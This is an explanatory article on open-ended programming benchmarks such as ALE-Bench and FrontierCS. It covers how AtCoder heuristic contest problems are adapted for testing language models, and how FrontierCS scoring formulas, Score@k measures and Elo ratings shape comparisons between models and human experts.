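# Open-ended coding benchmarks and the gap between language models and human contest participants

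## Scored programming contests and why models are tested on them

An open-ended coding problem is a programming task whose best possible answer is unknown or out of reach. A program written for one receives a numerical score for the quality of its output, whereas a solution to an ordinary exercise is marked right or wrong. Typical problems include planning delivery routes and packing awkward shapes into a small box. Programmers have competed on problems like these for years. In 2025, researchers began to build benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) from them to compare people with large language models, the text-generating AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

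### Two kinds of contest

Most programming contests are exact-answer contests, in which a program must produce correct answers on hidden test inputs within time and memory limits. The best-known examples are the International Olympiad in Informatics, for school students, and the ICPC, for university teams. Where the rules allow partial credit, a program must usually pass every test in a group to earn that group's points.

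AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests, invites 12 programmers in each of two divisions to its yearly onsite final, the AtCoder World Tour Finals (AWTF). The algorithm division is an exact-answer contest. According to the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm*, contestants faced five problems worth between 900 and 2,500 points each and earned a problem's points by solving it. Ties went to the faster contestant, with five minutes added for each incorrect attempt.

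The other division is a heuristic contest, in which everyone works on the same open-ended problem, or a few of them, and is ranked by total score over many test inputs. AtCoder says the aim of its regular series, the AtCoder Heuristic Contest (AHC), is to produce better solutions to problems whose optimal solution is difficult to find. Contestants may submit repeatedly without penalty, apart from a compulsory wait between submissions, which is five minutes in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*. The ranking shown during the final is provisional. Afterwards the organisers determine the result by running each contestant's last submission on a larger set of new inputs, so contestants gain nothing by tuning a program too closely to the provisional inputs.

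The pace of the work also differs. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025), the first benchmark to draw on AHC problems, describes short contests of about four hours and long ones of one to two weeks, with around 1,000 entrants in a typical contest. In the long contests, people keep rewriting their programs for days, and their scores rise gradually. Some keep improving their programs after the contest closes, and often beat the best score reached while it was open.

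### Why the programs search

One AHC problem, from November 2021, gives the program 1,000 delivery orders on a map. The program must choose 50 of them and plan the shortest route it can that collects and delivers each one, with two seconds of computing time per input. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that developed ALE-Bench with AtCoder, puts the number of possible combinations at roughly 10^200 in its announcement of the benchmark, *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*.

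Computer scientists call problems of this sort NP-hard. Anyone can quickly check that a proposed round visits every customer and stays under 50 kilometres, but finding such a round may take far longer. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem whose answers are quick to check. A method is "fast" in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.

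Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem. Most researchers believe that none exists, but nobody has proved it since the question, known as P versus NP, arose in 1971 (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic analogue, VP≠VNP, which specialists had long treated as a warm-up for P versus NP (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). P versus NP itself was still open.

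Small cases of an NP-hard problem can be easy. A van with four stops has only 24 possible orders of delivery, and a program can try them all. With 20 stops there are about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, and a program that tried a billion per second would need 77 years. Better exact methods can handle considerably larger cases, but AHC organisers combine large inputs with time limits of 2 to 10 seconds, which puts the exact optimum out of reach. Contestants therefore write heuristics, which IEEE's *Heuristic algorithms* describes as methods that trade the guarantee of an optimal answer for one that is good enough. These programs usually produce a valid answer quickly and spend the rest of their time looking for better ones.

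To see how, suppose the four-stop van leaves a depot, makes its deliveries and returns. The streets form a grid, and the distance between two points is the number of blocks east–west plus the number north–south. Stop A is 2 blocks east of the depot, B is 3 west and 2 north, C is 4 west and 2 south, and D is 6 east and 4 north.

A greedy program takes whatever looks best at the moment, which here means driving to the nearest unvisited stop. It produces the order A, B, C, D and a round of 40 blocks. Much of that distance is the 16-block drive from C, in the south-west, to D, in the north-east. Swapping B and C removes that drive and shortens the round to 36 blocks.

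Swapping any of the three pairs of consecutive stops in the new order lengthens the round from 36 blocks to 40 or 42, so a program that accepts only improvements stops at 36. The shortest possible round is 32 blocks, because the van must cover a span of 10 blocks east–west and 6 north–south and then return.

Simulated annealing, whose name comes from the slow cooling of metal, is a way out of such dead ends. The program proposes a random swap and always accepts it if the round gets no longer. If the round gets longer, the program still accepts the swap with probability exp(−increase/temperature), where the temperature is a number that starts high and gradually falls. For a swap that adds 6 blocks, the probability is about 55% at a temperature of 10, 5% at a temperature of 2 and a quarter of one per cent at a temperature of 1. Early in the run, then, the program wanders fairly freely, and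 towards the end it accepts almost nothing but improvements. One lucky course for the van looks like this:

| Order of stops | Legs, in blocks | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 2 + 7 + 5 + 16 + 10 | 40 | Greedy start |
| A, C, B, D | 2 + 8 + 5 + 11 + 10 | 36 | Swap shortens the round |
| C, A, B, D | 6 + 8 + 7 + 11 + 10 | 42 | Program accepts a longer round |
| C, B, A, D | 6 + 5 + 7 + 8 + 10 | 36 | Swap shortens the round |
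| C, B, D, A | 6 + 5 + 11 + 8 + 2 | 32 | Shortest possible round |

The program is not guaranteed to follow this course. From 42 blocks it may just as well go back to where it came from, so it makes as many swaps as the time limit allows and keeps a copy of the best round it has found.

Beam search, the other standard method, builds answers piece by piece. At each step, it extends every partial answer it has kept in all the permitted ways, scores the results and keeps a fixed number of the most promising, say 100. It repeats this until the answers are complete.

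Imajuku and colleagues write that fairly standard annealing or beam search is enough for some short contests, but that high scores in either format take reasoning about the particular problem and repeated testing. The contestant has to decide which changes the program should try, such as swapping neighbours, and how to update the score after each change without recomputing it from scratch. A program that evaluates ten times as many routes in its two seconds will often beat one with a neater idea. The program searches for a good route in seconds, and the contestant, human or machine, searches for a good program over hours or weeks.

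### Models, agents and harnesses

Saying that "an AI" took part in a contest can mean several different things, so readers need a few terms to interpret the results. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It can write a program from a problem statement, but it cannot run the program or see the score.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long stretch of working before its final answer. The ALE-Bench results list OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 as reasoning models, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as non-reasoning models. Writing out the working takes extra computation when the model is used. Computation during use, as opposed to training, is usually called test-time compute.

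A harness is the software around a model that runs its code, returns the results and determines what to try next. The model and harness together are called an agent. A harness may do little more than pass error messages back to the model, or it may have the model write hundreds of candidate programs and improve the best ones. Sakana AI built its ALE-Agent around Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding a search over many candidate programs and instructions about standard optimisation techniques. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described the company's entry at the 2026 finals as a model with a small harness for scaling test-time compute, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

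An agent's score measures the model and its harness together. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) names each agent by its model but notes that the harness is part of what is measured. Similarly, when one study tests a bare model and another tests a model with tools and hours of computing time, a difference between their results may not come from the models.

### Why pass-or-fail tests were no longer enough

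Until 2025, most coding benchmarks worked like exact-answer contests, posing problems with known solutions and counting how many a model got right. Models improved quickly on these tests, and in June 2025 Imajuku and colleagues wrote that they already rivalled advanced human contestants. They also wrote that the tests were showing signs of saturation, the point at which scores are too high to separate good models from very good ones. In December 2025, Mang, Chai and colleagues gave much the same reason for creating *FrontierCS*, a benchmark of 156 open-ended problems from several areas of computer science.

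Models had not saturated every exam. Mang's undated project slides, *Open-ended Code Generation Challenges for Evolving Intelligence*, support the claim that models "saturate real exams" with three scores: about 100% on AIME (an American school mathematics contest), about 80% on SWE-bench Verified (a set of repairs to real software), and about 45% on Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of difficult academic questions). Only the AIME score leaves almost no room for improvement. Mang and colleagues also acknowledge an exception within competitive programming, where only a few models could solve even one problem in the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark that its makers refresh every quarter. In 2025, some researchers were still writing harder pass-or-fail questions.

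Even a harder question provides little information if it is marked only pass or fail. Two programs that pass get the same mark, however much better one of them is, and so do two that fail. A quality score separates them. In one FrontierCS problem, a program must pack polyominoes (shapes made of unit squares, like Tetris pieces) into the smallest possible grid. A human expert's program filled 87% of the grid, and one by OpenAI's GPT-5 filled 47%. Both packings were valid, so a test that checked only validity would have passed both.

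A score of this kind can also rise above the best human result. Imajuku and colleagues consider this an advantage of ALE-Bench, because the benchmark can keep measuring progress after AI systems overtake the strongest people. The score still has a limit, though it may be unknown. In the polyomino example, the best possible packing fills between 87% and 100% of the grid, but nobody knows exactly how much. If the best programs on a problem are already close to the optimum, even a large difference in skill will change the score only slightly, and nobody can tell from the score alone that the programs are that close.

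ALE-Bench's developers also wanted to see whether a model could keep learning from trial and error and improving one program over a long stretch of work, as people do in the long contests. They were interested in industry too, where delivery routing, crew scheduling and power-grid balancing lead to the same type of problem. Mang and colleagues also valued automatic scoring because developers can use a score that rises with the quality of a solution to train a model as well as to test it, with the score serving as the reward in training.

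On both 2025 benchmarks, strong human programmers did much better than the models of the time. In July 2026, an OpenAI system finished ahead of every human finalist in both divisions of the AWTF, as reported in Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

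## How the benchmark problems are written and tested

The problems in ALE-Bench were first used in public contests, so its developers mainly had to package them for models to use. FrontierCS required more rewriting because most of the contest problems it draws on had correct answers.

### From contest to benchmark

By 1 May 2025, AtCoder had held 49 heuristic contests that counted towards contestants' ratings. Imajuku and colleagues, three of whom work at AtCoder, chose 40 problems that the company had written, 23 from short contests and 17 from long ones. One of the researchers, an administrator of the heuristic contests, picked a "lite" set of ten for comparing AI systems with one another. It has five short and five long problems, all fairly difficult and of different kinds.

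Each problem's package contains the statement in English and Japanese, a scorer that checks and marks a program's output, a visualiser that draws the output, and the final standings of the original contest. Human contestants never see the official scorer's code, but Imajuku and colleagues think a model gains little from having it, because the visualiser given to contestants reproduces most of it.

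A test starts when the researchers open a session, which has the same time limit as the original contest. Through its harness, the model can read the problem statement and the time and memory limits, run programs written in C++, Python or Rust, and view images of their output. Each program runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that imitates AtCoder's judging machines, with one processor and 2 GiB of memory. After each run, the model receives either an error message or the program's score, output, running time and memory use.

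The choice of machine affects how much a program can search. In AHC003, AtCoder found that most submissions ran a few per cent slower in the final tests than in the provisional ones, mainly because it was running so many submissions at once. Some exceeded the time limit, and AtCoder had to judge them again. Imajuku and colleagues therefore specify the processor for final scoring and supply scripts that set up a matching machine on Amazon's servers. Contests before the summer of 2023 used slightly slower hardware, but when the team re-ran some old solutions on the newer machines, the scores and rankings hardly changed.

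The rules let the model use unlimited computing power while it develops its program. It may search the web for general programming information, but may not visit sites containing words such as "AtCoder" or the name of the problem. Once the model has the problem statement, people may restart it after a technical failure but may not help it in any other way.

### AHC039, as a contestant meets it

AHC039 was a four-hour contest held on 10 November 2024. Its problem belongs to the lite set, and researchers have used it often since. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) reproduces the problem statement, which is about a fishing boat. The program receives the position of every mackerel and sardine in a square area of sea and must lay a net that catches mackerels and avoids sardines.

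The net is a single closed polygon whose sides all run horizontally or vertically. *EvoDuet* (2026), a study of AI systems that search the web while solving such problems, reports that the net may have at most 1,000 vertices and a perimeter of at most 400,000 units. The sea measures 100,000 units on each side. A program has two seconds per input. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) describes the score for each input as the number of mackerels in the net minus the number of sardines, plus one, with a minimum of zero. The final score is the total over 150 inputs.

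A net around the whole sea would use exactly the 400,000 units of perimeter allowed, so a contestant could catch every fish, sardines included. Scoring higher requires leaving sardines out, and some ways of doing so use more perimeter than others. Cutting a rectangle off a corner of the net adds two vertices and leaves the perimeter unchanged. Cutting a notch into a side adds four vertices and increases the perimeter by twice the notch's depth, because the net has to run in and back out. A square net with sides of 60,000 units has a perimeter of 240,000 units, which leaves enough for 80 notches 1,000 units deep. An arm reaching out to a distant shoal adds as much perimeter as a notch of the same length.

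Contestants do not see the 150 inputs, but they know how the organisers generate them. The generator places the fish using mixtures of Gaussians with random centres and spreads, so the fish form clumps that are dense in the middle and thinner towards the edge. Contestants can generate as many practice inputs as they like in the same way.

*Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming* (Veličković, Vitvitskyi and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) describes one way to build the net. The program divided the sea into large square cells, started from one of them and added cells to form a connected shape. It chose each new cell with a rating function, which at first subtracted the number of sardines in the cell from the number of mackerels. The researchers then used FunSearch to improve the function. In FunSearch, a language model repeatedly rewrites a function and the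 best versions are kept. The winning version also took into account the fish in the surrounding area and gave higher ratings to cells that touched several cells already in the net, which helps to keep the perimeter short.

AtCoder's *Submission #65734651*, a program for the same problem, stores the fish in a k-d tree, which repeatedly splits the sea in two by x- or y-coordinate. The program can then find the fish in a rectangle without checking every fish, so it has time to try more changes to the net.

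### Test runs and final tests

The DeepMind experiment also shows why a benchmark needs separate inputs for practice and for the final score. Veličković and colleagues improved their rating function on 150 practice inputs and scored 541,173 on them. On 1,500 new inputs, the finished program scored the equivalent of 528,285 per 150, about 2.4% less, even though they had since removed some inefficiencies and let the program pick the best result from four cell sizes. They had expected some of the function's features to suit only the practice inputs. A difference of this size can change a contest ranking. Their estimate for a fresh set of 150 inputs had a margin of about 2% either way, which covered 9th to 17th place.

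ALE-Bench has public tests for feedback and private tests for the final score. The public tests are 50 fixed inputs, or five in the lite version, and the model can run its program on them as often as time allows. It can also generate its own inputs. The same generator produces the public and private inputs, so practice scores are a reasonable guide to the final one. The model can request the private evaluation only once, and doing so ends the session.

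The full version's private inputs are the ones that decided the original contest. There are typically hundreds for a short contest and thousands for a long one. The lite version uses only the first tenth of the inputs from each long contest.

Human contestants were tested slightly differently. During a contest, AtCoder runs each submission on a hidden set of 50 to 300 inputs and shows the contestant the score. In long contests, as at the AWTF, a second set of inputs decides the final ranking, according to AtCoder's rules for AHC011. Short contests usually have no second set, so the scores that contestants see during the contest also decide the ranking. AHC032 had a five-minute wait between submissions, so contestants could make almost 50 attempts in four hours.

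A person in a short contest could therefore try several programs on the final tests, whereas a model in ALE-Bench must choose one without seeing those results. People could also watch the live standings and sometimes guess from a rival's score that a better approach existed. The benchmark doesn't include them because AtCoder keeps that data confidential. Other differences favour the models. Imajuku and colleagues acknowledge that a model working on a problem from 2021 can use algorithms and software that nobody had at the time.

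### Rewriting exact problems for FrontierCS

In December 2025, FrontierCS had 156 problems in two tracks. The algorithmic track had 107, mostly adapted from contests such as the ICPC and the International Olympiad in Informatics. The research track had 49 problems on operating systems, high-performance computing, AI, databases, programming languages and security. By 29 January 2026, Mang and colleagues had listed 172 algorithmic and 68 research problems on the project's GitHub page, and version 1.0 followed in February with about 240 problems.

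Each algorithmic problem goes through three stages. In the first, experts at the level of ICPC world finalists propose an existing problem and describe how they would change it. Reviewers consider whether the new version would allow several approaches, whether its scores would separate good programs from weak ones, and whether the statement is clear.

In the second stage, the team turns the proposal into a working test. They change the objective so that programs can earn partial credit, write a verifier that checks and scores each output, and prepare test data and a strong human solution. In the third stage, another expert reviews the problem and checks whether any known solution is optimal or nearly optimal, since that would leave little room for improvement. The expert also confirms that the human solution is much stronger than the best model's, which affects any later comparison between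 the two.

In World Map, for example, a problem from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, the program receives a set of countries and a list of the pairs that must share a border. It must fill a square grid with country numbers so that every listed pair touches somewhere and no other pair does. Cells touch only if they share an edge.

Suppose country 2 borders countries 1 and 3, which don't border each other. A three-by-three grid with country 1 in the top row, country 2 in the middle and country 3 at the bottom is a valid answer. A two-by-two grid with countries 1 and 2 in the top row and 2 and 3 in the bottom row also works, because countries 1 and 3 meet only at a corner.

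In the FrontierCS version, a program earns more points as its grid gets smaller, until it matches the human reference, whereas a pass-or-fail test would accept any valid grid within a fixed size limit. A grid with a wrong border still scores zero. The only good general method Mang and colleagues know of comes from a submission to the olympiad. It needs a grid 1.5 times as wide as the number of countries, and they do not know whether a better method exists. On one input with five countries and six borders, an expert's program drew a grid 7 cells wide, and GPT-5's drew one 15 cells wide.

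World Map is a constructive problem, one of three categories in the algorithmic track.

| Category | Problems in December 2025 | Example | What a better program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive | 27 | World Map | Draws a smaller grid |
| Optimization | 29 | Fill a bag from 12 kinds of treasure, within limits on mass and volume | Carries more value |
| Interactive | 51 | Work out a hidden order of 1,000 numbers by making guesses | Needs fewer guesses |

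The other two examples become open-ended in different ways. In the treasure problem, which comes from a 2024 ICPC contest, a slow program could in principle find the best load, but not within the one-second limit on the large cases. In the interactive problem, the program makes a guess and receives the number of correct positions out of 1,000. Its final answer must be exactly correct, and only the number of guesses is open-ended. A simple binary search takes about 10,000 guesses, and the experts' method takes about 6,000.

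An open-ended problem can include cases that somebody has solved. One FrontierCS problem involves fitting a given number of unit squares, which may be tilted, into the smallest possible larger square. Mathematicians have proved which packing is best for some small numbers of squares. Mang and colleagues require only that nobody has a practical way to find the optimum for every input.

### Research problems and their variants

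For the research track, the team asked PhD students in computer science to turn unsolved questions from their own work into problems. The problems need particular data, software or hardware, so each comes with its own environment and a script that scores solutions from 0 to 100. The scripts must run unattended on a fresh virtual machine and produce the same score every time, and they may not use a language model as a judge.

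In one of these problems, the program receives a million points, each described by 128 numbers, and builds an index for finding the point closest to a new one. Programs that search longer usually find the right point more often, so the program's designer has to trade speed against accuracy. The team made several variants of this problem with different accuracy and speed requirements. Variants of other problems may, for example, tighten the memory limit or move the program from an ordinary processor to a graphics chip.

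Mang and colleagues count each variant as a separate problem because different limits can call for different strategies. That is a fair reason to test the variants separately, but counting them this way means that the 49 research problems come from fewer than 49 underlying tasks. A model that is good at nearest-neighbour search will probably do well on all the variants of that problem. The average score over the track is therefore weaker evidence of general ability than an average over 49 unrelated problems would be.

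### Keeping the tests hidden and difficult

Every FrontierCS problem is supposed to come with a way to generate new test cases. In the polyomino problem, the program must pack every distinct shape made of up to a given number of squares. There are 21 shapes with a maximum of five squares, and a maximum of six adds another 35. Raising the maximum produces an endless series of harder cases, but there is only one case for each maximum, so outsiders could reconstruct a hidden test by guessing that number. Hidden tests are harder to reconstruct when the generator chooses its inputs at random, as the one for AHC039 does.

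The developers publish some of the test cases so that people can check their programs, but withhold the full set and the human solutions, except for the polyomino problem's solution, which they released as an example. People submit their programs to be included on the leaderboard. ALE-Bench relies more on trust because research groups run the private evaluation themselves, under rules that forbid their systems from looking at the private inputs.

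Mang and colleagues have three ways of making FrontierCS harder as models improve:

- They can add new problems.
- They can keep a problem's statement but reduce the time or memory allowed, use larger or more awkward inputs, or set stricter targets.
- They can improve the human solution or raise the threshold for full marks.

They argue that these methods keep different versions comparable. The second and third keep the question the same, but they can change the score a program receives. Under the current marking scheme for World Map, a program whose grid is always twice as wide as the number of countries earns 89 points out of 100. If somebody found a method that needed a grid only 1.2 times as wide as the number of countries, and the developers adopted it as the reference, the same program would earn 83.

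Adding problems can shift the average much further. GPT-5 Thinking averaged 10.87 points per algorithmic problem on its first attempt in December 2025 and 23.10 in January 2026, after the developers added 65 problems. If nothing else had changed, the model would have had to average about 43 on the new problems to produce that increase. Either the new problems were much easier for it or something else about the test had changed. A FrontierCS score therefore means little without the version or date.

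### Breadth, authors and freshness

ALE-Bench's problems are quite varied in subject, including routing, planning, puzzles, controlling several agents at once and drawing conclusions from uncertain data, but nearly all of them require a program that runs on an ordinary processor for a few seconds. Mang and colleagues criticise the benchmark for covering a narrow range of problems written by a few recurring authors. FrontierCS also includes code for graphics chips, database design and a task in which the program must find the shortest input that triggers a known security flaw. The two collections overlap a little because the FrontierCS team adapted some problems from ALE-Bench.

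FrontierCS problems may come from a wider range of authors than AHC problems. AtCoder credits wata with writing both AHC003 and AHC012, though two contests are weak evidence about the other 38. The FrontierCS paper lists 39 contributors besides its advisers, but not all of them necessarily wrote problems. A wider range of authors makes it less likely that a model will do well by suiting one person's style. However, each AHC contest has had many entrants, who had a good chance of finding mistakes in the statement or scorer, while a new FrontierCS problem has had only a few reviewers.

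Both collections include problems that models may have seen in training. Veličković and colleagues chose AHC039 because the contest took place after Google had released the model they were using, so the model could not have learned from it. But a model trained in 2026 may have seen several good solutions, because the winner has published an account of the winning method and other people's programs are available online.

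Some researchers deliberately give the system a solution to start from. On AHC039, *EvoDuet* started with a program by ALE-Agent that had placed fifth. On AHC058, another contest problem in the same study, it started with a program that did nothing and scored zero. A high score on AHC039 is much less impressive when the system starts from a fifth-place program than when it starts from an empty file.

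Generating new inputs does not solve this problem, because a model that remembers a good method can use it on any input. The same applies to the rewritten problems in FrontierCS. The human reference for World Map came from the original olympiad, so a model that had learned that solution could score highly on the new version. Imajuku and colleagues checked for contamination by comparing models' results on contests from before and after the models' training data ended, and found no noticeable change. They still plan to add new problems, and AtCoder's 10 to 18 contests a year give them a regular supply.

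## How a program's output becomes a score

FrontierCS converts every result into points from 0 to 100 so that results in different units, such as the width of a World Map grid and the number of guesses in the hidden-order problem, can be averaged. AtCoder has less need for a common scale because each AHC contest ranks entrants only by their total for that contest.

### The scale from 0 to 100

Mang and colleagues fix the scale for each problem with two programs. The baseline solution, a trivial program, marks zero points. The reference solution, which experts wrote, normally marks 100. Where a larger result is better, the usual formula is:

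score = 100 × clamp((result − baseline) / (reference − baseline), 0, 1)

The clamp changes numbers below 0 to 0 and numbers above 1 to 1. A score of 50 means the program's result was halfway between the baseline's and the reference's.

In the treasure problem, for example, the baseline is a simple greedy program and the reference is an improved version of the program that won the original challenge. GPT-5's program earned 74 points. If the baseline had filled a bag worth 95 coins and the reference had filled one worth 100, a score of 74 would correspond to a bag worth 98.7 coins, not 74% of the reference's value.

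An invalid output scores zero, and so does a program that exceeds its time or memory limit. Within those limits, a faster program doesn't score higher on the algorithmic track unless the problem statement says otherwise. In Inspect Evals' *Frontier-CS*, the UK AI Security Institute's implementation of the benchmark, each test case on this track gives a ratio between 0 and 1, and the problem's score is the mean of these ratios.

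### Three problems worked through

In World Map, if K is the width of the grid and N the number of countries, the formula compares the ratio R = K/N with the reference's ratio, R' = 1.5:

score = 100 × clamp((6 − R) / (6 − R'), 0, 1)

A grid six times as wide as the number of countries earns nothing. In the five-country example, GPT-5's grid was 15 cells wide, so R was 3 and the score was 100 × (6 − 3)/4.5, or about 67. The expert's grid was 7 cells wide, so R was 1.4. That is slightly better than the reference ratio, so the formula gives 102, which the clamp reduces to 100. GPT-5's program therefore earned two-thirds of the points with a grid of 225 cells, more than four times the expert's 49.

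The hidden-order problem, called Permutation Guess, has a simpler scale. A program that needs about 10,000 guesses earns 0 points. The score rises by one point for every 40 fewer guesses, up to a maximum of 100 at about 6,000 guesses.

It may be possible to use far fewer guesses than the expert. A thousand numbers have about 4 × 10^2567 possible orders. Each reply is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, so k replies can distinguish at most 1,001^k orders, and no method can always succeed with fewer than 856 guesses. The best practical method may need far more. But a program that needed 3,000 guesses would use half as many as the expert and earn the same 100 points.

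Square Packing has a more complicated formula. For n unit squares, it compares the side L of the program's container with three other lengths:

- √n is the side of a square with exactly the same area as the n small squares, so no packing can be smaller.
- L₀ is √n rounded up to a whole number, the side needed if the program simply lines the squares up in rows.
- s is the side of the reference packing, which for up to 100 squares is the best one that people have found.

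| Side of the container | Score |
|---|---|
| L = √n | 100 |
| √n < L ≤ s | 95 + 5 × min(1, 1.1 × (s − L)/(s − √n)) |
| s < L < L₀ | 1 + 94 × min(1, 1.1 × (L₀ − L)/(L₀ − s)) |
| L ≥ L₀ | 0 |

For ten squares, √n is about 3.162, L₀ is 4 and s is about 3.707. Gemini 2.5 Pro arranged the squares in rows, which required a side of 4 and scored 0 points. A side of 3.85 would score 54 points, and the best human packing scores 95.

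Because of the factor of 1.1, a program earns 95 once it has covered 1/1.1, or about 91%, of the distance from 4 to 3.707. Any packing with a side of up to about 3.73 therefore scores the same as the best packing.

Mang and colleagues set the human mark at 95 to leave room for better packings, but for ten squares the human side length of 3.707 is already the smallest possible. Above 100 squares, the developers replace the human record with four copies of the reference for a quarter as many squares, rounded up. A program that scores more than 95 on one of these inputs has beaten that construction, which may be much easier than beating a person who has worked on that number of squares.

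### What a point is worth

A ten-point improvement can be large on one problem and tiny on another. The table also includes a fourth problem, in which the program plays two-player poker against a fixed opponent and is scored on its average profit per hand.

| Problem | Zero points | Human result | Cost of ten more points |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Map, 5 countries | Grid 30 cells wide | 7 cells wide, 100 points | Grid 2.25 cells narrower |
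| Permutation Guess | 10,000 guesses | 6,000 guesses, 100 points | 400 fewer guesses |
| Square Packing, 10 squares | Side of 4 | Side of 3.707, 95 points | Side 0.028 shorter |
| Poker | Profit of 8 chips a hand | Profit of 12 chips, 54 points | 0.7 to 3.3 more chips a hand |

The scoring scale for poker is also uneven. An extra chip of profit per hand adds about 13 points at the bottom of the scale and 14 in the middle, but only 3 once the profit passes 14 chips. Full marks require a profit of 20 chips per hand. The human entry was a simple strategy that estimated its chance of winning by simulation and bet everything when the chance exceeded 75%. It scored 54 points, compared with 36 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25 for GPT-5. Problems like this one and Square Packing help to explain why the human solutions averaged 95.41 rather than 100 on the algorithmic track in December 2025.

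Scores on some research problems depend little or not at all on the human result. For one piece of GPU code, the score is 100 × (1 − new running time/old running time). Code that runs twice as fast as the original earns 50 points, and code that runs ten times as fast earns 90. Going from ten to twenty times as fast adds only 5 points, and no code can earn 100.

On the security problem, a program that finds no input triggering the flaw scores 0, while any input that triggers it earns more than 60 points. An input as short as the known example earns 80. A human expert's program found a 79-byte trigger, and GPT-5 found a 577-byte one. If the known example were also 79 bytes long, the expert's input would score 80, and GPT-5's would still score just over 60 despite being seven times as long.

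The choice of baseline affects the score just as much. In the polyomino problem, the score rises linearly from 0 at the baseline's density to 100 at the reference's. The expert's packing filled 87% of the grid and GPT-5's filled 47%. GPT-5 would earn 40 points if the baseline filled 20% of the grid, but only 15 if it filled 40%, while the expert would earn 100 in both cases. Better baselines across the whole benchmark would lower the models' average and widen the gap to the human solutions, even if the programs stayed the same.

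For this reason, ratios between FrontierCS scores mean very little. A program with 60 points isn't meaningfully twice as good as one with 30, because a new baseline would change the ratio. On a single problem, a higher score does show a better result, apart from ties like those in Square Packing.

### What the two ends of the scale hide

A program that crashes and one that works but does slightly worse than the baseline both score zero. Mang and colleagues noticed that, on the algorithmic track, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote code that ran within the limits and produced valid output but wasn't optimised enough to beat the trivial baseline program.

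Scores can drop more sharply on research problems. In one variant of the nearest-neighbour problem, described in Mang's slides, a program must find the right point at least 80% of the time before it earns points for speed, which is measured relative to the best human design. A very fast program that was right 79% of the time would score zero.

The cap at the top matters more for comparisons with people. If a model needs only 3,000 guesses in Permutation Guess but produces an invalid grid in World Map, it would score 175 and 0 without the cap, an average of 87.5. With the cap, it scores 100 and 0, an average of 50, while the reference solutions average 100 on the same two problems. A model therefore loses points wherever it falls short of the reference and gains almost nothing for beating it elsewhere, so it has to match the reference on almost every problem to reach the same average.

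Capped scores are a sensible way to test whether a model is reliably as good as an expert, but a poor way to find out how often it is better. Mang and colleagues offer an option that removes the cap, partly so harnesses that improve a program over many rounds can measure whether the latest version is still an improvement. In an average of uncapped scores, however, one very high score could make up for dozens of failures.

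### One attempt and several

Models don't write the same program every time, so FrontierCS reports results for one attempt and for five. Score@k is the best score over k independent attempts at a problem, and Avg@k is the mean over those attempts. If a model scores 0, 20, 0, 60 and 35 in five attempts, its Score@1 is 0, its Avg@5 is 23 and its Score@5 is 60. FrontierCS publishes the average of each measure over all the problems in a track.

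Avg@5 estimates the score a user can expect from one attempt, and it depends less on luck than Score@1 does. Score@5 is the score of the best of five programs, chosen by its score on the benchmark's own tests. A user without a good test of quality would have to guess which program to keep.

Pass@k is the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts scores above zero. A score above zero means only that the program beat the baseline, so a packing that earned one point would count as a pass.

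In December 2025, Gemini 3.0 Pro had a Pass@1 of 65% on the algorithmic track and a Score@1 of 29. Dividing the score by the pass rate gives an average of about 45 points on the problems it passed. Its Pass@5 was 83%, meaning that at least one of five attempts beat the trivial program on 83% of problems, but Pass@5 does not measure how often the model matched the human solution.

### Elo ratings between models

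The results from December 2025 had no ratings, but Mang and colleagues added an Elo rating for each model to the leaderboard of 29 January 2026. Elo ratings come from chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Here a "game" compares two models' single attempts at the same problem.

The team calculates the ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength and adjusts the strengths to best fit the observed wins and losses. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated d points above another should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their games, or about 64% for a 100-point lead.

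The leaderboard calls these ratings "difficulty-normalized". Scoring 5 against an opponent's 2 on a hard problem counts as much as scoring 95 against 60 on an easy one, so it matters less how generous each problem's formula is. This removes part of the trouble with baselines, because moving a baseline changes the sizes of the scores but not their order, except when it pushes programs to zero and creates ties.

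Ratings and averages can disagree. Suppose one model scores 90, 30 and 30 on three problems and another scores 10, 40 and 40. The first has the higher average, 50 against 30, but the second wins two games out of three. Something similar may have happened on the January leaderboard:

| Model | Score@1 | Avg@5 | Score@5 | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 24.83 | 23.89 | 41.44 | 1193 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 23.10 | 22.58 | 39.73 | 1196 |

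DeepSeek 3.2 was ahead on all three averages, but GPT-5 Thinking's rating was three points higher. Perhaps GPT-5 Thinking won slightly more often and by smaller margins. The difference could also come from games against the other five models, since the method fits all the ratings together. A three-point lead predicts a win rate of only 50.4%, so the two models are practically level by rating.

Elo ignores the size of each win, so it loses most of the information a quality score was meant to add. It also doesn't measure progress over time. The seven ratings average 1,200 on both the algorithmic and the research track, which looks like a midpoint the developers chose. If every model doubled its score on every problem without reaching the cap, no rating would change.

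The leaderboard lists an average for the human solutions but no Elo rating, so the ratings do not measure how far the models are from people. The models' ratings come from comparisons among seven models, so they are not comparable with AtCoder's ratings, which come from contests among people, even though the numbers look similar.

### Raw totals in heuristic contests

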